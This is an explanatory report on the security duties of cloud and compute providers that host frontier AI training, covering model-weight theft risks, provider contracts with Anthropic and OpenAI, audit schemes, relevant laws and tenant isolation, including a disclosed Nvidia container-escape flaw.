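# Security obligations of cloud and compute providers that host frontier AI training

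## What a compute provider holds during a training run

A compute provider owns or operates the machines on which another company trains or runs AI models. The developer is the company that rents the machines and owns the model. It is also the provider's tenant, one of several customers. Most frontier developers rent at least some of their machines, because a large training run occupies tens of thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, and few companies can build that much capacity quickly enough on their own.

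The developer most wants to protect the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and the necessary code can run and alter the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would target the weights. Reproducing a model takes the data, the methods and the computing power, and RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the model's basic design and ordinary computing to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). By then, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked and could not be retrieved.

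A developer that rents compute needs the provider to assure it that other tenants cannot reach its work, that the weights stay confidential, and that the provider's own staff cannot read or change the weights unnoticed. The value of each assurance depends on what is stored on the machines.

### One run, step by step

Take a model with one trillion weights, a round number that keeps the arithmetic easy. The developer copies its training data and code to the provider's storage. Scheduling software then divides the job among thousands of GPUs, processors that carry out a great many multiplications at once. (Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same work.)

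At each step, the GPUs take in a batch of text, predict what comes next, and measure the error. For every weight, they calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. They combine these gradients over the cluster's network, and an algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts every weight slightly.

The optimizer needs a memory of its own. Adam, a very widely used one, keeps two running averages for each weight, and engineers usually add a more precise copy of the weight itself. In a common arrangement the working copy takes 2 bytes per weight, the gradient 2, the precise copy 4 and the two averages 4 each:

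10¹² weights × (2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 16 terabytes

A thief would need only 2 of those 16 terabytes to use the model, but would also want the optimizer state to continue training it.

GPUs fail often at this scale. While training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from hardware faults. The training software therefore periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and optimizer state from which the run can resume. In the example, each checkpoint is about 12 terabytes because it omits the gradients and the working copy, which are easy to recreate. A GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold only a small part of the model, so the live weights are spread across many machines. A checkpoint collects them in one storage system, which may have different administrators from the GPUs. Early checkpoints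 are worth little, but the last few are worth nearly as much as the finished model.

The rest of what the provider holds is smaller but still sensitive. The code contains the architecture (the model's design) and the training methods, and the data may include licensed or private text. Logs record how quickly the model is improving, and a crash report can contain part of whatever was in memory. RAND excluded architecture and data from its study, partly because an engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it.

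A provider also learns about a tenant without opening its files, because it can see how many machines the tenant uses, for how long, and how much power they draw. Some providers compete with their tenants, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic warned investors in October that these three may "gain insight" into its business and compute requirements (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

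### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers classify data by what is happening to it, because the protections differ. Data at rest is data in storage, including the training set, the code, and the checkpoints. Encrypting it is routine and adds little overhead, but the protection depends on who holds the keys. If the provider's key system can decrypt a checkpoint without the developer's consent, the encryption protects against a stolen disk but does little against the provider.

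Data in transit is data moving over a network. Encrypting it is standard between buildings but less common inside a cluster, because GPUs continuously exchange gradients and pieces of the model over high-speed links, and encrypting that traffic can slow the run.

Ordinary encryption does not protect data in use, which is data in a processor or its memory while the machine works on it. A GPU cannot do useful arithmetic on weights encrypted this way, so the software decrypts them before loading them, and they normally stay readable in memory for as long as the job runs. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for training a frontier model. Anyone with deep enough control of the machine can in principle read what is in its memory. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to block the machine's operator from accessing that memory, is the main attempt to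 prevent this.

### Forms of rental

The provider's control over the machine depends on what the developer has rented. The table shows the usual division of control, though large contracts often differ.

| Form of rental | Building, power, repairs | Hardware and firmware | Layer beneath the operating system | Operating system | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated cluster | Provider | Provider, sometimes to the developer's design | Varies by contract | Usually developer | Developer |
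| Bare-metal servers | Provider | Provider | None, apart from the provider's control hardware | Developer | Developer |
| Virtual machines | Provider | Provider | Provider | Developer | Developer |
| Managed service | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Developer, using the provider's tools |

With virtual machines, the provider runs a program called a hypervisor that divides one physical server into several virtual ones. A bare-metal tenant gets the whole server, without a provider-run hypervisor. A dedicated cluster gives one tenant all the servers in a group, generally with their network and storage. In a managed service, the developer submits a job and the provider runs nearly everything beneath it.

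Dedicated hardware improves security because no other customers share it, but the provider still employs the people who replace failed parts. The provider usually also runs the management plane, the systems it uses to start, update, monitor and repair machines.

Even a developer's "own" data centre can leave much of this with other companies. Forlini reported that under the Anthropic Direct programme, partner companies will secure the sites and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment, with $125.2 billion in rent over five years. This removes a competitor from the arrangement, but outside companies still run the data centres.

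### Who rents from whom

Anthropic's IPO filings describe its providers in unusual detail. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the 10 November amendment puts the company's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. The table's entries for the three large cloud contracts come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter account of the 2 November amendment. The row on Anthropic and SpaceX comes from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of both companies' filings. The price of Google's rental from SpaceX comes from *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (The Straits Times, 2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, and the exit terms come from *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors).

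| Tenant | Provider | Amount | Term | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only for the provider's serious, unremedied breach |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Same |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Same, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
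| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | SpaceX | $920 million a month, about $30 billion | October 2026 to June 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice, after 31 December 2026 |

Anthropic owes the three cloud minimums whether or not it uses the machines, unless the provider commits a serious breach. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes this condition from the October filing. If Anthropic lost confidence in a provider's safeguards, it could move its work elsewhere, but it would still have to pay unless the lapse met that contract's definition of a serious breach.

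OpenAI also spreads its work over several providers. In autumn 2025 it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Microsoft and announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. It also rents from Oracle, in a deal the press valued at about $300 billion, and from CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out GPUs, under contracts worth up to $22.4 billion. These amounts date from when the deals were announced.

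SpaceX is an unusual provider because it rents computing capacity to a competitor. It owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, and began renting out xAI's data centres in May 2026. According to its filing that month, quoted by Willison (2026), Grok 5 was in training at Colossus II while Anthropic was renting capacity across Colossus and Colossus II. Anthropic may not share the older site with Grok. It announced that it was taking all the capacity at Colossus 1, more than 220,000 GPUs, and Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relayed a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to use that site for Grok because of slow links and mismatched chips. At Colossus II, the two companies' machines share at least a campus, but the published terms do not make clear how far they share networks, storage or repair crews.

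The exit terms have changed more than once. Under the May filing, either party could leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's final prospectus in June added a three-month initial period before that, at a price of $1.25 billion a month. Cape Fear Advisors found that by October Anthropic was describing two agreements, one that neither side could cancel before January 2027 and another that neither could cancel before March 2027, with the 90-day notice period running from those dates and the price rising to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

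In June, SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it did not have to file the Anthropic agreements publicly, partly because the short notice period let either side leave easily. It added that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or go to its own models. Outsiders therefore cannot look up in SpaceX's filings whatever the agreements say about access and confidentiality. When a tenant leaves, the next user of its machines may be a rival developer, possibly SpaceX itself, so it is important to erase old checkpoints and memory. SpaceX does have a strong commercial reason to keep Anthropic content. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue.

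SpaceX disclosed that Google keeps ownership of its content, AI models and related data under their deal. This term concerns legal title, and a company can own a file that someone else can read.

None of the disclosed terms divides Anthropic's rented capacity between training and inference (running a finished model for users). Much of it may be for inference, since The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* traced the rush for capacity to demand for the products Claude Code and Cowork. The split has limited bearing on the secrecy of the weights, because serving a model also requires a complete copy of it in memory. A provider that hosts training also holds the optimizer state, the data, the methods, and models that nobody outside Anthropic knows about yet.

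### Who might reach the weights

Another tenant might get past the isolation between customers if it is weak or a shared component has a flaw. An outside intruder needs no account and may find the provider's management plane a better target than the developer, since one break-in there could give access to many customers' machines. A technician has a legitimate reason to handle the hardware. Executives rarely touch a server, but they can instruct the people who do, and they have a motive to misuse that authority when the provider trains its own models.

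A government may serve the provider with a legal demand, and may forbid the provider to disclose it. Its intelligence service may also break in or recruit an employee. The provider can resist infiltration, but its best defence against a lawful order is to be technically unable to comply.

The developer's own staff are a danger too, and a provider can do little about an engineer whom the developer itself has authorised.

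### RAND's scale

These adversaries differ enormously in means, so "secure" says little until someone specifies against whom. RAND supplied the usual yardstick, five security levels that run from SL1 to SL5:

- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop professional hackers working opportunistically.
- SL3 should stop organised criminal groups and insiders.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state cyber agencies.
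- SL5 should stop the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND also catalogued 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, including stolen passwords, software flaws, bribery, supply chain tampering and physical entry. It included a vector if there was evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented on it agreed it was an emerging but likely threat, or if several experts reported cases that were not public. RAND then estimated which class of attacker could use each vector. These estimates are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and reported significant disagreements among them. The scale's levels are best read as informed judgements about attackers, not measured probabilities of theft.

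Developers have since set security targets in similar terms. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended SL2 for models that reach certain thresholds of dangerous capability, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Anthropic uses its own scale, and the ASL-3 security standard it activated in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. That would put it somewhat short of SL3, because RAND includes insiders at that level. Both companies' positions date from 2025 and are targets rather than tested results.

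RAND wrote its measures for developers. But when a developer rents machines, the provider hires the guards, vets the technicians and installs the firmware, so a developer aiming for SL3 or above needs the provider to meet part of the standard.

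## What providers promise, what auditors check and what the law requires

A developer that needs its provider to meet part of a security standard can ask for a contractual promise, an independent auditor's report, or technical evidence that it can check itself. Companies call all of these "assurances", but strictly only the promise is an obligation, because it is the only one the developer can sue over. The report and the technical evidence help the developer judge whether the provider is keeping that promise.

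### Promise, finding and proof

A contract sets out what the provider owes and who pays if it fails. It can cover conduct that no instrument measures, such as an executive asking a technician to look at a rival's files, but it is not evidence that the provider is keeping its promises. Once the developer discovers a breach, it can claim damages and may be able to end the contract, but neither remedy recovers a file that has been copied.

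An audit provides outside evidence that certain safeguards existed and, in some schemes, that they worked during a past period. The provider usually chooses and pays the auditor, and largely sets the scope of the audit. The auditor examines samples within that scope and cannot vouch for anything after the audit ended. When a safeguard fails, the auditor notes an exception or the provider loses a certificate. The developer seldom has much of a claim against the auditor, and the provider still owes the developer only what their contract requires.

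Technical proof is evidence that the developer's own computers can verify. The main form is attestation, a report signed by the hardware that identifies the device and the software running on it. A simpler form is encrypting checkpoints with keys that the provider never holds. Such measures can protect the developer even from a dishonest provider, and they work in advance, because the developer does not send the weights if the check fails. But an attestation covers only one device at one moment, and it assumes that the hardware is sound. If someone bypasses the hardware's protections, the check may still pass, and the developer quite possibly has no legal claim against anyone.

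A provider's statement that its staff cannot read a tenant's weights gives different levels of assurance depending on where it appears. In a contract, it is a commitment about how the provider will behave. In an audit report, it means that access restrictions worked in the cases the auditor sampled. Only technical evidence can support the claim that staff are unable to read the weights, and only for the machines and attacks that the evidence covers.

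### Where the line of responsibility runs

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under a "shared responsibility model". In Amazon's version, the provider handles security "of" the cloud and the customer handles security "in" the cloud. Google, Microsoft and Oracle publish similar models. Each party secures what it controls, which depends on the type of rental. On bare-metal GPU servers, the developer secures the operating system and everything that runs on it, along with its own accounts, encryption settings and code.

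Model weights fit poorly into this division of responsibility. Every provider classes them as customer content, which makes the customer responsible for securing them, but the provider installs the memory chips that hold them and updates the firmware. A security executive writing for CoreWeave acknowledged the difficulty, asking "Who owns model weight integrity?" and advising buyers to have responsibilities defined explicitly before they sign a contract.

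Standard terms mostly favour the provider. In its customer agreement, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, promises to take "reasonable and appropriate measures designed to help you secure Your Content". The promise is only to help, and the customer must configure the services properly and protect its own content, for which AWS suggests encryption. AWS may access that content "as necessary to maintain or provide the Services" or to obey the law. Maintenance is a broad category in a training cluster, where hardware often fails. AWS also disclaims any warranty that content will be secure, and limits its liability to what the customer paid for the relevant services in the preceding 12 months. It excludes liability for "the value of your content", which probably matters more than the cap to a developer whose content is a frontier model.

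CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) are, if anything, harsher on customers. The company reserves the right to "access, read, preserve, and disclose" information for purposes that include security problems, technical faults and support requests. It limits its liability to 12 months' payments and accepts none for customer data. It can take up to 180 days to delete data after a customer asks.

Google, Microsoft and Oracle have used broadly similar standard terms, which let them use customer data to deliver the service and generally cap their liability at about a year's fees. The exceptions to the cap differ. Google has excluded infringement of the other party's intellectual property. Microsoft has excluded breaches of confidentiality, but its liability for customer data has remained capped.

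Providers can also change their standard terms. AWS may revise its agreement at any time by posting a new version. Google's cloud terms, as archived in August 2020, were more restrictive. One of the grounds on which Google could change its security terms required that the change not degrade the overall security of the services.

### What large tenants negotiate

Frontier developers negotiate their own terms instead of renting on standard ones, and most of what they negotiate stays secret. Two contracts are public, with parts redacted, because CoreWeave filed them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Confidentiality clauses in one of them help explain why so few are public. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, makes its own terms confidential and bars CoreWeave from filing them with the SEC without OpenAI's consent, which OpenAI may not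 unreasonably withhold.

OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave gives it stronger protection than the public terms do. CoreWeave "shall not access, intercept, use, share or disclose Processed Customer Data". The main exception is when the law compels it to, and it must then give OpenAI written notice beforehand. There is no general exception for support or technical faults. CoreWeave may collect statistics on uptime, errors and capacity use, but not in a form that would reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information. If OpenAI defaults, CoreWeave must remove OpenAI's technology, configurations and confidential information from the servers before giving them to another customer.

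OpenAI may also test CoreWeave's systems by probing and attacking them, an unusually strong right because it lets a tenant gather its own evidence. But OpenAI has to give CoreWeave the results, which become CoreWeave's confidential information, shared only where the tested systems follow OpenAI's specifications. CoreWeave's other tenants may therefore never learn of a weakness that OpenAI finds.

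OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave keeps the basic division of responsibility, making OpenAI "solely responsible for securing the Customer Environment and the Processed Customer Data", except where CoreWeave or a subcontractor causes an incident by breaching the agreed security standards. CoreWeave must protect OpenAI's data at least as rigorously as its own and keep up with industry standards such as SOC 2 and ISO. An exhibit sets further minimums, but the filed copy of the contract gives only the exhibit's title. If OpenAI wants anything stricter, the contract treats the request as a new feature, which CoreWeave supplies at cost plus a margin unless doing so is impracticable. Under these terms, a developer that decides it needs SL4 from its provider would have to order and pay for it.

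CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta lets CoreWeave use Meta's data "as necessary to provide the Services". CoreWeave must follow industry practice, including encrypting data in storage and in transit, and Meta may cut off CoreWeave's access to data if Meta reasonably determines that CoreWeave has violated the agreement. The general liability cap does not apply to breaches of confidentiality. However, under the agreement a breach of the privacy or security sections "shall not constitute a breach of Section 7", the confidentiality section, so liability for most data thefts is still capped.

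| Contract | When the provider may access the tenant's data | Who secures the data | Limit on liability for a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, standard | To run or maintain the service, or to obey the law | Mainly the customer, with AWS's "help" | 12 months' fees, and nothing for the content's value |
| CoreWeave, standard | Security, technical faults, support, legal demands and other purposes | Mainly the customer | 12 months' payments, with liability for customer data disclaimed |
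| CoreWeave with Meta | To provide the service, or to obey the law | CoreWeave to industry practice; Meta for its own accounts | A separate cap, blacked out |
| CoreWeave with OpenAI | Essentially only under legal compulsion | OpenAI, unless CoreWeave breaches the security standards | Arguably none; otherwise a separate cap, blacked out |

The public knows the prices, dates and exit rights in SpaceX's deal with Anthropic, but no security terms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported at the time of signing that the companies had not disclosed terms, and later filings disclosed mostly commercial terms. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Google's contract with SpaceX allowed Google to leave after a month's grace, or take fewer chips for a lower fee, if SpaceX had not delivered the promised GPUs by 30 September 2026. SpaceX has disclosed no comparable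 right for a security failure.

Anthropic's right to leave SpaceX on 90 days' notice may partly make up for that, because Anthropic could leave on suspicion alone, whereas it generally must prove a breach before leaving any of the three large clouds. Leaving would be hard, because Cape Fear Advisors put the SpaceX capacity at roughly 325,000 GPUs and few other companies could replace it in three months. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, so a theft that frightened them could cut its income while most of its computing bill stayed the same.

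### What auditors look at

Buyers most often ask for a SOC 2 report, a format that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants maintains. The provider describes its system and controls (the safeguards it claims to run), and an accounting firm tests them against set criteria. Security is always in scope, while confidentiality, availability, privacy and processing integrity are optional. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report covers whether they operated over a period, commonly six to twelve months.

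The details of a SOC 2 report matter more than whether a provider has one. A buyer needs to know which services the auditor examined, whether the criteria included confidentiality, which exceptions the auditor found, and whether the provider left out subcontractors such as the building's owner. CoreWeave says it has a current Type II report for its bare-metal and Kubernetes services (Kubernetes is software for scheduling work across many machines). It claims only "alignment" with ISO 27001 and two related standards, which, unlike certification, does not require an outside body to agree.

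ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Certifiers check whether an organisation identifies its risks, chooses controls to suit them and reviews the results. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and an organisation may leave some out if it justifies the choice. FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services that hold federal data, is more prescriptive. At the highest level, its traditional route requires about 400 controls, yearly assessment and monthly vulnerability reports, and its penetration tests include attempts to get from one tenant's environment into another's. Approval covers only systems within a defined boundary, which may well exclude a commercial training cluster.

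None of these schemes lists model weights or AI accelerators as something to test. The newest scheme that could fill this gap is the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Its first version, published in July 2025, had 243 control objectives in 18 domains, one of which was model security, and listed model theft among the threats it addressed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), released in June, gives instructions for auditing the companies that run the infrastructure.

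| Scheme | What the assessor tests | Period | Weights or accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the provider's stated controls worked | Commonly 6 to 12 months in the past | Not named |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the organisation manages security risk systematically | Three-year certificate, with yearly checks | Not named |
| FedRAMP | Whether a defined system meets federal controls | Yearly assessment, with continuous monitoring | Not named |
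| AI Controls Matrix | Whether general and AI-specific controls exist and operate | Independent assessment at least yearly | Model security has its own domain |

The guidelines call for closer scrutiny of some items than others. For many items, the auditor examines policies and looks for evidence that someone reviewed them in the past year. For software development, the auditor also inspects threat models, code samples, scan results and the handling of secret keys. For one item, the auditor checks whether the provider can see automated responses to a tenant's unusual use of resources. The Cloud Security Alliance also tells auditors to apply professional judgement, so two competent auditors could reasonably examine the same cluster to different depths.

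General controls, such as vetting technicians, reviewing their permissions and encrypting disks, make any data harder to steal, including model weights. But a provider can pass a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit while its administrators are technically able to read a GPU's memory, because that ability is not a defect in ordinary cloud design. A pass under any of the four schemes also does not correspond to a level on RAND's scale, which is based on the attacker's abilities.

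### On whom the law lays the duty

Most of the new AI statutes bind the developer. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, which this report calls the developer.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model". The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duty also applies to developers that rent their machines. Article 55 places no direct duty on the company that owns the data center, so these developers can meet their duty only by passing parts of it on in the rental contract. If a developer fails to meet the duty, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

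The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories set a security goal that specifies which attackers they mean to stop, including insiders. They also keep a register of every place where unreleased weights are stored, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and run background checks on employees and contractors who could access them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. They signed as developers, so when Google hosts Anthropic's model, Anthropic is responsible for the Code's commitments about that model.

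The EU law that does apply to compute providers is the NIS2 Directive, a general cybersecurity law covering 18 critical sectors (Atlantic Council, 2026). Cloud services and data centres are among the businesses it names. Large ones must manage their security risks, including those from their suppliers. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The maximum fine for the most important entities is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. NIS2 applies to a company because of the service it sells, so Google and Microsoft have these duties as hosts whether or not they also build models.

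NIS2 applies to companies from outside the EU that offer cloud services there. Regulators have yet to settle whether an American provider's duties under it then extend to a cluster in Tennessee that the provider rents to another American company. In March the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, described the EU's instruments as untested.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders or outsiders. A violation can cost up to $1 million. SpaceX's framework for Grok must cover Grok's weights, but the statute does not require SpaceX to do the same for Claude's weights in its data centres. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor and legislature agreed to amend it in December 2025, is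 similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Two of the six companies, Google and SpaceX, host Anthropic. Standards that do not yet exist may determine whether an auditor at SpaceX will examine how it treats a tenant's weights as well as its own. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave are not among the six.

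| Instrument | Developer | Compute provider | A company that is both, when it hosts another's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Bound | Reached only through the developer's contract | Not bound for the tenant's model |
| EU Code of Practice | Committed if it signs | Not covered | Not committed for the tenant's model |
| NIS2 | Not bound merely for developing models | Bound if it offers services in the EU | Bound |
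| California SB 53 | Large developers bound | Not bound | Not bound for the tenant's model |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers bound from January 2027 | Not bound | Not bound for the tenant's model |
| White House accord | Six named companies, voluntarily | Only if among the six | Unsettled |

In the United States, these instruments leave a compute provider's security largely to its contracts with tenants, who negotiate with limited information. The Atlantic Council's brief found that cloud providers do not disclose all the flaws in their own services that require no action from customers. Microsoft and Google said in 2024 that they would assign public identifiers to critical flaws, but each company decides which flaws are critical. A flaw without an identifier cannot enter the government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The Cyber Safety Review Board,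 which investigated the 2023 compromise of Microsoft's email service, recommended fuller disclosure. The government dissolved the board in early 2025.

Mandatory incident reporting has also been delayed. Congress passed a reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022, but when the brief was published in March 2026, the final rule had been delayed until May. The brief recommended that Congress re-establish the review board with power to compel evidence, and that the White House's cyber office lead a program for sharing data on cloud flaws.

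The brief also warned that buyers are tempted to put security second when computing power is scarce, and that newer AI-focused providers may lack the mature security operations of the large clouds. Both points are plausible, but the brief offers no measurements to support them. Its conclusion that the organisations building the most consequential AI systems "lack the ability to demand transparency" from their infrastructure is too strong, because OpenAI demanded a fair amount and got it. However, what OpenAI learns under that contract stays private, so it doesn't help smaller developers on standard terms.

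### A case: an employee copies the weights

Suppose a technician at a compute provider has legitimate access to the storage system and copies the latest checkpoint of a developer's unreleased model. The provider and the developer are both American companies that also do business in the EU. The technician has probably committed theft of trade secrets, a federal crime that carries up to ten years in prison, but is unlikely to have enough money to cover the loss.

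Under its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave must monitor its systems for suspicious activity and notify OpenAI in writing "without undue delay" once it becomes aware of an incident (the exact deadline is redacted in the filed copy). It must also preserve the evidence and cooperate with OpenAI's investigation. If data is copied on the provider's side, the developer may have no logs that show it, so detection may depend on the provider.

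Developers' duties to report stolen model weights to governments vary. A developer that signed the EU's Code of Practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes the exfiltration of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. The AI Act itself defines a serious incident by harm to people, property, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights, so a theft with no visible consequences fits that definition poorly. California requires the developer to report a theft only if it leads to death or bodily injury. New York will require developers to report an incident within 72 hours, but the December 2025 amendments moved its definitions closer to California's, so a theft with no visible consequences may fall outside them too.

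If NIS2 covers the cluster, the provider would have to report a malicious breach of customers' data on the directive's timetable, because the EU's detailed rules for cloud services classify such a breach as significant. In the United States, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to its investors. The provider and the developer each make that judgement about their own business, so a theft that is ruinous for the developer could in principle be immaterial to the provider.

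Liability depends almost entirely on which contract applies. If a developer paid $1 billion a month for the affected services under AWS's standard terms, AWS's liability for a stolen model would be capped at $12 billion after a year, but only $4 billion after four months. The developer could recover less than the cap because the agreement excludes the value of the content, lost profits and lost customers, leaving chiefly the cost of investigating and cleaning up. If the stolen model harmed other people and they sued, AWS would not have to indemnify the developer under the standard agreement, and the developer might have to indemnify AWS for claims about its use of the services.

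Under CoreWeave's contract with Meta, the theft would most naturally count as a breach of the security section, for which the cap on liability is not public. Meta could try to avoid the cap by alleging gross negligence, since New York law governs the contract and New York courts generally refuse to enforce liability limits in such cases. Meta would have to show a serious failing by CoreWeave itself, beyond one employee's dishonesty.

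OpenAI would have the best position if its model weights were stolen. Its contract with CoreWeave exempts breaches of confidentiality from both the liability cap and the exclusion of lost revenue and, unlike Meta's contract, does not take security failures out of the confidentiality section. It also classes losses from an unauthorised disclosure of OpenAI's data as direct damages when a confidentiality breach caused them. CoreWeave would presumably reply that the theft was a failure of its security standards, which has a separate, redacted cap, and that it had protected the weights with the care the contract requires. No court appears to have ruled on such a clause in a theft of model weights. If OpenAI won the argument, the contract would not limit its damages, but it could collect only what CoreWeave and its insurers were able to pay.

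## Tenant isolation

Tenant isolation is the set of measures that stop one tenant from reading, altering or disturbing another tenant's work. It addresses the risk of model theft by other customers of the same provider, but not by anyone else.

Weight confidentiality is a wider goal than tenant isolation, because it requires that nobody obtains the weights without the developer's permission. Either can fail while the other holds. For example, another tenant might crash a training run without learning any weights, which is a failure of isolation only. Isolating tenants from each other also does not protect them from the provider, which builds and runs the barriers between them and can usually bypass those barriers. Even if no other customer can touch a developer's servers, cables and disks, an administrator with the right credentials can still copy the developer's latest checkpoint.

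### Where the separation happens

Providers separate tenants at several layers. Some layers back each other up, but others block different routes to a tenant's data, so a strong hypervisor does not help if the storage system gives one customer access to another's files.

The hypervisor gives each virtual machine its own operating system, so an attacker has to break the hypervisor to get from one machine to another. A container packages a program with the files it needs. All the containers on a server share one operating system, so they need fewer computing resources than virtual machines but are easier to escape from.

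A data-processing unit (DPU) is a small computer on the server's network card, with its own processor, memory and operating system. It lets a provider give a tenant full control of a server and still enforce network rules from outside it. CoreWeave runs its Kubernetes clusters without a hypervisor and uses Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPUs for routing, firewalls and separating tenants' traffic.

Several tenants may share the switches beyond the card. On Ethernet, the provider gives each tenant a virtual network. On InfiniBand, a fast network common in training clusters, it assigns partition keys, which determine which machines can communicate. Storage systems have their own access rules. A GPU's memory may keep one job's data until something overwrites it, so the driver or firmware has to clear the memory before another tenant's program runs.

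| Layer | What it keeps apart | When one developer rents every server in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Virtual machines on one server | No longer needed against other tenants |
| Container | Programs on one server | Separates only the developer's own jobs |
| DPU | The server and the provider's network controls | Still needed |
| Network partition | Groups of servers on common switches | Still needed, unless the switches are dedicated too |
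| Storage rules | Tenants' files on common storage | Still needed, unless the storage is dedicated too |
| Clearing of GPU memory | Successive users of one GPU | Needed when the machines change hands |
| Management plane | Tenants and the systems that control every machine | Still needed |

### Container escapes

On 17 July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to Nvidia GPUs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* showed that a malicious container could take full control of the server it ran on. On a shared server, the attacker could then steal or alter every other customer's models. The attacker needed only to run a container image of their own choosing, which many AI clouds let customers do, and the server did not have to be reachable from the internet. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity.

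Wiz had reported the flaw in May through Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and Nvidia issued its bulletin on 15 July. The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and Nvidia's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on clusters. The corrected versions are 1.17.8 for the toolkit and 25.3.1 for the Operator, according to Nvidia's list as reproduced by ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre. MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no exploitation, but CISA made it within a day of Wiz's post, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone exploited the flaw later.

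AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025) offered the corrected toolkit as an update that customers had to install themselves. A year later, some providers still had the old version. Between April and July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, most of them neoclouds, which are newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) reported that at several providers their test program escaped its container and gained full control of the virtual machine around it. They call this a good example of layered security, since the virtual machine was a second barrier. That is fair, but they did not try to break out of the virtual machine, so the test shows only that the second barrier existed, not whether it would hold.

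### Shared AI platforms

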